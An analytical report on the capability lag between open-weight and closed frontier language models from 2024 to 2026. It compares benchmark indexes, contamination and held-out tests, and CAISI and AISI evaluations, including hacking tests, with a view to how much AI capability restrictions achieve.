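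The average lag is more useful for judging a restriction that moves with the frontier, because it measures how far behind refused users are on an ordinary day. For a restriction on one fixed capability, the relevant figure is how long open models took to reach that capability. The lag at release is closer to this, but it measures only the shortest wait for anything new that the open model can do. Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's best score, but Kimi K3.1 Pro also brought weaker abilities that earlier open models had lacked, and open-model users had waited longer for those because closed models had reached them before Fable 5.1.

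In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI averaged the horizontal distance at each score level and got three months. In its 2026 update, it averaged the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May and got four months. The two averages are therefore not quite the same measurement.

### How far off can the figure be?

Because the scores are uncertain, the measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 an ECI of 158 (interval 155 to 166) and the open model Kimi K2.6 an ECI of 152 (interval 148 to 159). It refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. That rule gives the average lag of four months for early 2026. The average would be six months if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

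The 5% rule favors open models, especially those with the fewest test results. A poorly tested open model has a wide interval, so it will more often come out ahead by luck, which makes the lag look shorter, all else equal. The stricter rule avoids this, but it would treat an open model as still behind if it fell short by a fraction of a point. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126, which seems reasonable. Even so, the 90% interval around the average lag in that analysis ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

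New models' abilities are especially hard to estimate precisely. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the interval around that estimate was wider than any other model's (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

There are also few models near the frontier to compare with. Closed developers release a new leader every few weeks or months, so the best closed score rises in steps, and a small change in an open model's score can change which closed model it is matched to. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's open model Ergo are 14 points apart, at 337 and 323. But closed models reached those scores 84 days apart, so Ergo's lag, measured on the same day, is almost three months longer.

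A researcher can give a range instead, from the closed model just above the open one to the model just below it, or fit a smooth trend to each group and measure between the lines. Trend lines use more of the data, but they can hide a sudden change of pace. For Kimi K3, the choice of method and index changes the lag from about five weeks to six months:

| Index | Method | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
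| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Closest US models above and below (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Trend lines (scaling01) | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model to match it (Raschka) | 95 days |
| ECI, preliminary | Closest US models above and below (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, preliminary | Trend lines (scaling01) | 6.1 months |

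Raschka counted from the release of the weights and scaling01 from the announcement, but that explains only a small part of the spread. Differences between the indexes explain more of it. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is strong at coding. Epoch AI's early results showed the model well behind on hard mathematics, which lowered its ECI score.

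Saturated tests make the comparison even harder. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on 58 competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 95%. But Mythos Preview led by 80% to 42% on PortBench, a test of translating software between programming languages, so the mathematics scores don't show that GLM-5.2 is the better model. Near the maximum score, one or two problems can also have a large effect on the odds of a correct answer. Going from 96% to 99% means solving fewer than two more of the 58 problems, but it multiplies those odds by about four. Epoch AI guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Developers can also train towards public tests, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

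Weak elicitation can instead make the lag look longer than it is. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through better prompts, tools and settings. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI did no special tuning of the open models in its hacking tests and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A serious attacker could spend weeks on such tuning, so for misuse the true lag may be a little shorter than the measured one.

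The last problem, which exact scores would not fix, is that models with the same index score can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involved images. The lag also varies by skill. On a scale CAISI fitted to all its tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. On a scale fitted only to CAISI's hacking tests, it matched a closed model from February 2026 and was about four months behind.

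A general index can therefore miss an open model that would undermine a restriction. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its field. An open model built mainly to find software flaws could match a restricted hacking model even if the index showed it a year behind.

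## How far behind were open models from 2024 to 2026?

Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Since early 2025, most estimates have put the best open model between two and six months behind the public frontier. Indexes differ on whether the lag kept shrinking during that time.

### The long wait for GPT-4

Epoch AI made its first estimate in November 2024, after analysing hundreds of models released since 2018. It concluded that the best open models were about a year behind, TIME reported. The main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the first version of GPT-4 but came out about 16 months later, in July 2024. The lag varied widely by test, and Epoch AI put it at 6 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 20 months on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

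Later measurements of how long open models took to match GPT-4 mostly agree. Epoch AI found that an open model caught up on the ECI after about 14 months, when DeepSeek-V2 came out. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 405B, to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of difficult coding tasks.

But Llama 3.1 405B was already well past GPT-4 when it came out, so it was less than 16 months behind. In Epoch AI's tests it answered 51% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 33%. Raschka, who looked for the first closed model to reach Llama's score, put it only 71 days behind. Its release came 71 days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. On the ECI, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so there was no gap until OpenAI released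 o1-mini that September.

So one release can support a lag of 16 months, 71 days or zero. The 16 months measure how long GPT-4's abilities stayed out of reach of open-model users, which is the relevant lag for a restriction on a fixed capability. The 71 days measure how far behind the frontier those users were in July 2024. The two figures differ so much because the closed frontier had barely moved. It rose by about 4 points on the ECI in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 20 points in the 14 months up to GPT-5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

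### DeepSeek and the reasoning models

The frontier advanced again on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The full version, o1, followed in December. In Epoch AI's tests, o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems.

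DeepSeek then released two models within a month. Estimates of the first model's lag differ by a factor of almost three. That model was DeepSeek V3, released on 26 December 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the longest estimate, using version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It measures the lag at release for the 23 open models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open model. DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older, the widest gap among the 23.

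Cloutier and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a composite of tests from that period. That puts it seven and a half months behind GPT-4o. On the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025, DeepSeek V3 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the first closed models to beat it were o1-preview and o1-mini. By that measure, it was three and a half months behind them.

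The ten-month peak is probably too high. Artificial Analysis chose the version 4.1 tests to distinguish between 2026 models, and models from 2023 and 2024 get few answers right. As yaroslavvb warns, the order of models near the bottom of the scale is noisy. A difference of a point or two there can change which closed model an open one matches, which can shift its measured lag by several months.

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. On MATH Level 5 it scored within 2 percentage points of OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out 11 days later, and Epoch AI took this as a sign that the gap had narrowed significantly. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, which matches the time since OpenAI released o1-preview. But on the tests Cloutier and colleagues used for the reasoning period, R1 was still 12.1 points short of o1, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May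 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The first reasoning model therefore had a lead of a little over four months or about twice that, depending on the tests.

DeepSeek also took the lead in open weights from Meta. According to Epoch AI, Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133.5 on the ECI, below the 136.2 of a DeepSeek V3 update from two weeks earlier. In November 2024, TIME had suggested that the next Llama might further shrink the gap between open models and the frontier.

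### Did the lag keep falling after early 2025?

Cloutier and colleagues make the clearest case that it did. They divided the history of language models into three periods (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and asked how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Because tests saturate, they used different ones for each period. They ran most of the tests themselves, set up the open models as users would have at release, and scored every model relative to the best result of its period.

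They say the time open models take to catch up halves with each period. It was 8.5 months for reasoning models, which implies roughly 17 months for the early models. They date the agent period from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed that model 4.8 months later.

That trend rests on three points, and the last depends on which frontier model the lag is measured from. They start from Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out two and a half weeks later, scored higher on their tests. An open model, GLM-5.2, took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is less than 8.5 months but well over half of it.

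Closed developers also began releasing models much more often. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning period and every 51 days in the agent period. Open models' lag fell from 8.5 months to 4.8 months between the two periods, but rose from about two closed releases to about three.

The gap also fell on the Intelligence Index, where yaroslavvb's series peaks at DeepSeek V3 and then drops to between two and three and a half months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, had the smallest gap on record, at 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5.2 followed in June, 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. CAISI's tests had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

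The ECI does not show that the lag fell. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of about three months since January 2023 and an average score gap of 7 points (90% interval 0 to 14). For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or six under its stricter rule, and a score gap of 8 points (interval 7 to 11). It calls the new gap slightly larger. The difference is too small to show that the lag rose, since four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI calculated the two averages differently, but it is evidence against the idea that the lag was steadily disappearing.

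The wide interval around the first score gap partly reflects how much the gap changed over those three years, from the long wait for an open model to match GPT-4 to the weeks when Llama 3.1 405B was level with the frontier. The individual scores in the 2026 update suggest that the gap also changed a lot within 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.8 in July, about three months after OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3. In December, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5, still below o3, which was then seven and a half months old. By that time, Gemini 3 Pro had raised the closed frontier to 153.5. Each score has an interval about ten points wide, so the exact lags are uncertain, but open models appear to have gained very little between July and December.

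Open models then narrowed the gap. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which put it between GPT-5, from eight months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro, from five months earlier.

An 8-point gap could also take longer to close than a four-month lag suggests. Epoch AI compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In July, scaling01 estimated that Z.ai was gaining about 16 ECI points a year and Moonshot about 14. At those rates, they would need six or seven months to reach where the frontier was when they started.

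### Why the indices disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the Intelligence Index's emphasis on coding and agent tasks. More specialised tests by Epoch AI also show longer lags. Its research list, *Open-weight models*, reports a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test from September 2026, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months on hacking.

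The Intelligence Index has also changed. On 4 June 2026 Kimi K2.6 led the open models with a score of 53.9, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). Two weeks later yaroslavvb recorded GLM-5.2 as the best open model yet, with a score of 51. The later score came from version 4.1, which used different tests, so the drop doesn't mean open models got worse. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, according to Artificial Analysis. Scores quoted in news stories from different months therefore can't be compared directly. Raschka used the Progress Index instead because it puts models from different years on a common scale.

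Some of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from when the lag is measured. Raschka measures it on the day the leading open model is released, when it is shortest. The figures fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released 100 days after 27 July, when Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's. If no other open model overtook Kimi K3 on the Progress Index in that time, the lag grew from 95 days to almost 195 and averaged nearly five months, which is close to the ECI estimates. The average would be lower if GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, overtook Kimi K3.

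The table converts the main estimates to months. In Raschka's first three rows, the closed models are those released on the date reached by counting back the lag.

| Date | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag (months) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | GPT-4 | 14 | ECI (Epoch AI) |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | 16 | Several benchmarks (Epoch AI, in TIME) |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | 2.3 | Progress Index (Raschka) |
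| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 | Intelligence Index v4.1 (yaroslavvb) |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | 7.5 | Own composite (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | o1-preview, o1-mini | 3.5 | ECI, from the scores of October 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | 4.3 | Progress Index (Raschka) |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated | o1-preview | 8.5 | Own composite (Cloutier and colleagues) |
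| January 2023 to October 2025 | Average | – | 3.5 | ECI (Epoch AI) |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | Own composite (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 | Intelligence Index v4.1 (yaroslavvb) |
| January to May 2026 | Average | – | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) | ECI (Epoch AI) |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | Intelligence Index v4.1 (yaroslavvb) |
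| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 | Own composite (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5 | 3.1 | Progress Index (Raschka) |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1 | Progress Index (Raschka) |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 5.7 | Progress Index (Raschka) |

On every index, open models have caught up with new closed models much faster since 2025 than they did with GPT-4. No general index shows the lag returning to a year or open models staying at the frontier, although they have matched or beaten closed models on particular tests. Whether the lag has grown or shrunk since early 2025 is much less certain. The measures that favour coding and agents show it falling, while the ECI shows it holding roughly steady or rising a little.

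All of these estimates use public release dates, so they also depend on how long closed developers wait to release finished models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. They guess that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the general release of the related Fable 5. The gap between the laboratories is therefore larger than the table suggests, but public dates are the right ones for someone choosing between the closed and open models available.

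Forecasts from these trends have been unreliable. In mid-2026 Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a straight line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis index, which reached zero on that date. The company, which sells AI services, was half joking and warned that a single benchmark might be an incomplete measure. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. In July, scaling01 extended the trends on two indices and got conflicting results. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but would never catch up on the ECI.

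### Who leads open weights now

At the start of December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company published the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as being in the class of models with about 3 trillion parameters, with a context of a million tokens, enough for several long books.

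The best American open model was Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on 1 December. Two days later, Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In June, the best American open model had been Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Artificial Analysis reported that it scored 47.7 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6 and 39.2 for the next American open model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. The June scores come from a different index, so they don't show whether the gap between American and Chinese open models has shrunk.

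Which of the two leaders is ahead also depends on the task. Amazon (2026) published results for both when it launched Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro led on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, by 77.9% to 74.2%. Ergo led on tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, by 65.4% to 58.6%. Those tasks may well suit Ergo, though Amazon says it kept the task data out of training.

In the same results, open models appear to have caught up with closed models on one test but could seem years behind on another, so a single comparison can be misleading. On DeepSWE, both open models beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 71%. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%.

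Even the second result is consistent with a lag of a few months. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored far higher on Terminal-Bench Science than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 9%, and GPT-5.5, which scored 6.3%. Opus 4.8 came out in late May and GPT-5.5 in April, so they were about five months and six and a half months old when Kimi's weights were released. The score gap between Kimi and newer closed models is large because closed models improved so quickly on this kind of work over the summer and autumn.

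The gap between the leading Chinese and American open models matters little to attackers, who can download either, but it matters more to governments. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing models like Ergo, open models would trail the frontier by the same amount, because the leading weights come from Moonshot. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available, but new capabilities would reach open models only as fast as American developers released them, and the best American release is about six months behind.

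## Is the lag longer on tests developers cannot prepare for?

The lag is probably longer on tests developers cannot prepare for, although it is hard to say by how much. *How far behind are open models?*, a spring 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that studied 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Most general estimates of the lag rely at least partly on public tests, so they may understate it.

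### How a public test can flatter a model

The simplest problem is contamination. Developers train models on text from the web, where public benchmark questions often appear with their answers. Unless a developer filters these out, the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working out the solution.

A developer can also train a model for a specific test without using any of its questions. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by building training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) that closely mimic the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. A model drilled on fixing bugs does get better at fixing bugs, but its score rises by more than its ability on unfamiliar work.

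Developers can also report selectively, because they choose the tests, settings and rival models when they publish their own results. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a small model, gives it 74.2% on the software engineering test DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%. Those scores may be accurate, but they don't show how the model would do on tests that DeepSeek left out.

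Closed developers can do all of this too, so it makes the lag look shorter only if open developers gain more from it. Suppose closed models improve by 3 points a month and an open model is really eight months, or 24 points, behind. If practice on similar tasks adds 12 points to the open model's score and nothing to the closed models' scores, the open model will appear to be four months behind.

Open developers may gain more than closed ones from preparing for tests. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones, because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models. He says leading US companies pay enormous sums for new training environments, which the companies following them, often in China, later buy at a steep discount. He thinks Chinese developers can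 currently keep up on any test that someone can turn into a training environment. But he also considers their models strong and calls it naive to attribute their success to overfitting.

A held-out test keeps its questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Developers who know roughly what the test involves can still train on similar tasks.

### The 17-benchmark study

The LessWrong study used eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. The private tests included WeirdML, which the study's team runs, and the nonprofit METR's time-horizon tests, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete about half the time. Most of the data came from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results.

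The study sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to cross several thresholds, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open model to cross them, on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. If the same pair of models gives the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the study counts that lag only once. The study draws smoothed trends through the roughly 110 resulting data points, each dated to the release of the open model.

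These lags tend to be longer than ones based only on an open model's best score, because a new open model can close gaps that opened at very different times. One commenter asked how one data point could put Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, ten months behind when it seemed closer to the frontier. The reply was that the model itself was less than ten months behind, but it had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months. The study's 8 to 10 months is therefore better compared with its own 4 to 6 months on public tests than with the four months Epoch AI found on its general index.

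Even that comparison has problems, most of which make the private lag look too long:

- People who run private tests avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers' servers, so they often run the models through other hosting companies. Those companies sometimes set a model up badly, which lowers its score.
- Private tests often miss new open models. The same commenter noted that METR had last tested a Chinese model from November 2025. The study threw out thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the result, but this took judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first decisions, and the authors overruled it only to let more data points in.
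- The first model to cross a threshold may have had a lucky run. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky.
- Some private tests are less private for closed developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The ARC-AGI tests, which are abstract puzzles, send their questions to closed developers' servers whenever someone tests a closed model.

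Public tests may also understate the lag for reasons unrelated to contamination. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of expert-level questions, every open model counted as the first to reach a threshold was counted on a score reported by its own developer.

So the true difference in lag between private and public tests is probably smaller than in the headline figures. But the authors speculate that the lag is longer on real work than on private tests, because developers also train on the kinds of task that private tests contain.

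The study found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since then on both public and private tests. This conflicts with Cloutier and colleagues' finding that open models catch up twice as fast in each period. The evidence for the early part of the trend is weak, because developers reported many of the early scores themselves, including about 70% of those on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The study also predates Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it can't show whether the lag was still growing in the second half of 2026.

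### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A government evaluation published on 1 May 2026 found a similar split within one model's results. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out: PortBench, CAISI's own software translation test, and a non-public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. CAISI found an overall lag of about eight months, much longer than DeepSeek's own figures implied. It also found that on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

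The table shows CAISI's scores, with the widest gaps between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro first.

| Test | Domain | Held out | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | No | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench | Software engineering | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Yes | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | No | 81% | 79% | 74% |
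| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | No | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | No | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | No | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96% | 95% | 96% |

On the last six tests, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6, ahead by one to five points on four and behind by one and five points on two. CAISI's own results on those tests are consistent with a lag of about two months. On the first three tests, V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6, which accounts for most of the difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month one.

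Some of the small gaps may also be misleading, since all three models scored at least 90% on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics tests, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, estimates that the model trails the frontier by about three to six months, rather than only two. It also says that V4 Pro was slightly worse than the frontier closed models on public agent benchmarks and was approaching the level of Claude Opus 4.5 on DeepSeek's internal agent tests. Opus 4.5 was five months old when V4 Pro came out, so these unpublished tests suggest a lag of at least five months.

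### How good are the objections to CAISI's result?

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that the three tests with large gaps have too much influence on the overall result. CAISI weights its five domains equally. Of the nine tests, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test are each the only one in their domain, so each gets a fifth of the weight. PortBench, one of two software engineering tests, gets a tenth. Together the three carry half the weight, while the three mathematics tests share a fifth. Someone who cared less about abstract puzzles could reasonably estimate a shorter lag. Brand and Lambert point to the ECI, on which the gap after R1 was roughly three to seven months.

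CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them because V4 Pro did badly on them. But that doesn't show that it gave each benchmark the right weight.

The hacking score is less reliable than the others because it is partly an estimate, but the gaps on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 don't depend on it. An earlier CAISI evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found the same pattern. The model scored about three points below GPT-5 on GPQA and slightly above it on one mathematics test, but it scored 40% on the hacking test Cybench, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. Cybench is public, so secret questions can't be the whole explanation. Open models may have been weaker at long tasks that involve using tools.

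Brand and Lambert also note that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards, but the difference seems to matter little. According to a commenter on the LessWrong study, the official scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were both about six points higher than CAISI's. V4 Pro would have to gain far more than that from the official method to close a gap of 17 or 33 points.

Brand and Lambert's objection to the test setup is harder to answer. CAISI ran every model as a simple agent with a fixed budget, not in the harnesses developers train their models to use, such as Claude Code. Better setups would probably raise all the scores, but nobody knows whether they would narrow the gap. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in real use than Lambert does.

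Some critics also doubt that a US agency can judge Chinese models fairly. On the discussion site Hacker News, the user ollin leaned towards thinking that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks, but also offered a less charitable summary: "US models do best on benchmarks that only the US government can run". An evaluator could bias the results without cheating if it looked harder for bugs when an American model did badly.

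CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which rules out some mistakes. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so it wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only agent tasks like PortBench. Stronger evidence is that other evaluators found much the same thing. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-2, several independent groups ran the private tests in the LessWrong study, and DeepSeek's internal tests also put V4 Pro well behind. The lag on unfamiliar work looks longer than two months, though it may be shorter than eight.

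### Furniture, mathematics and office work

Open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's furniture test, which few developers are likely to have trained for. The test uses 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes how a model has to spot assembly mistakes, such as a bracket facing the wrong way. To do this, the model must work out a three-dimensional structure from a flat picture and compare it with the correct design. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% ten months later.

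The seven-month lag on this test is longer than the four-month lag on Epoch AI's general index, as one would expect if open developers gain more from preparing for familiar tests. But the test is so small that, if each photograph counts as one question, chance alone could move a score by about 10 points either way. The best score rose by about 5 points a month, so the lag could easily be five months or nine. The longer lag may also reflect a weakness with images rather than with unfamiliar tasks.

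The gap can vary widely between tests with unpublished questions. Kimi K3, for example, scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%, The Decoder reported. OpenAI has access to the problems, but that can't explain Anthropic's results. The Decoder also reported that Kimi K3 came first on a public ranking of web design code, where people vote for the result they prefer.

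Kimi K3 was almost at the frontier on another private test, AA-Briefcase, which tests office work by having models read through large sets of files and produce documents such as spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 1543, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 1574. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 just 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, had scored 727 points less than Kimi K3. Moonshot couldn't have trained Kimi K3 on the test's questions, but it could have trained it on other office work. Whether developers have trained models on similar tasks may therefore matter more than whether the questions are secret.

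### Is misuse more like a held-out test?

Displacement depends on what open models can do for someone with a harmful goal, and no benchmark measures that directly. Serious misuse probably resembles held-out tests more than public ones. An attacker who breaks into a company's network finds a mixture of old software, unusual settings and custom code that no developer put into a practice task. The work may also take many steps, so small weaknesses add up. Lambert says open models' lack of robustness shows in long sessions, where users have to restart them more often than Claude or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

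If that inference is right, restrictions keep more of their benefit than public scores suggest. In the earlier example, a year-long restriction on one capability kept 42% of its benefit with a five-month lag, the middle of the study's range for public tests. With a nine-month lag, the middle of the range for private tests, it would keep 75%.

The inference is much weaker for routine misuse. Writing a scam email is close to ordinary office work, which open models have been trained on extensively. The inference could also stop holding for some kinds of hacking, because a computer can automatically check whether an exploit works, which makes it easy to train models to write exploits. DeepSeek already advertises V4.1-Flash as the best open model on hacking tests, so at least one developer of open models now competes on them.

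## Is the lag longer for hacking?

The lag for hacking is probably about as long as the general lag. Most measurements from 2026 put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tests, but the results vary a lot between skills. Open models have caught up on a popular test of triggering known software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro can also attack some simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Open models have been much weaker at building exploits, the skill that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

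Estimates of the general lag depend heavily on the method, so the general and hacking lags are comparable only when the same evaluator has measured both. AISI's comparison covers only hacking. CAISI and Epoch AI have measured both, and they disagree about which is longer.

### What AISI and CAISI found in July 2026

AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. A data analyst with little security knowledge could typically solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest usually need someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

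GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the gap with Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task, and the open models matched the same closed models.

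AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network attack mentioned earlier, involves about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and it finished level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

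DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by at least seven months on this range, which is at or above the top of AISI's overall result of 4 to 7 months.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls on a range. The model may have lacked the skill for a particular step, or it may have lost track of a long plan, which would be a weakness in any long job.

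The lag appears to have shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. But both open models in the July comparison matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, in April. AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat those jumps.

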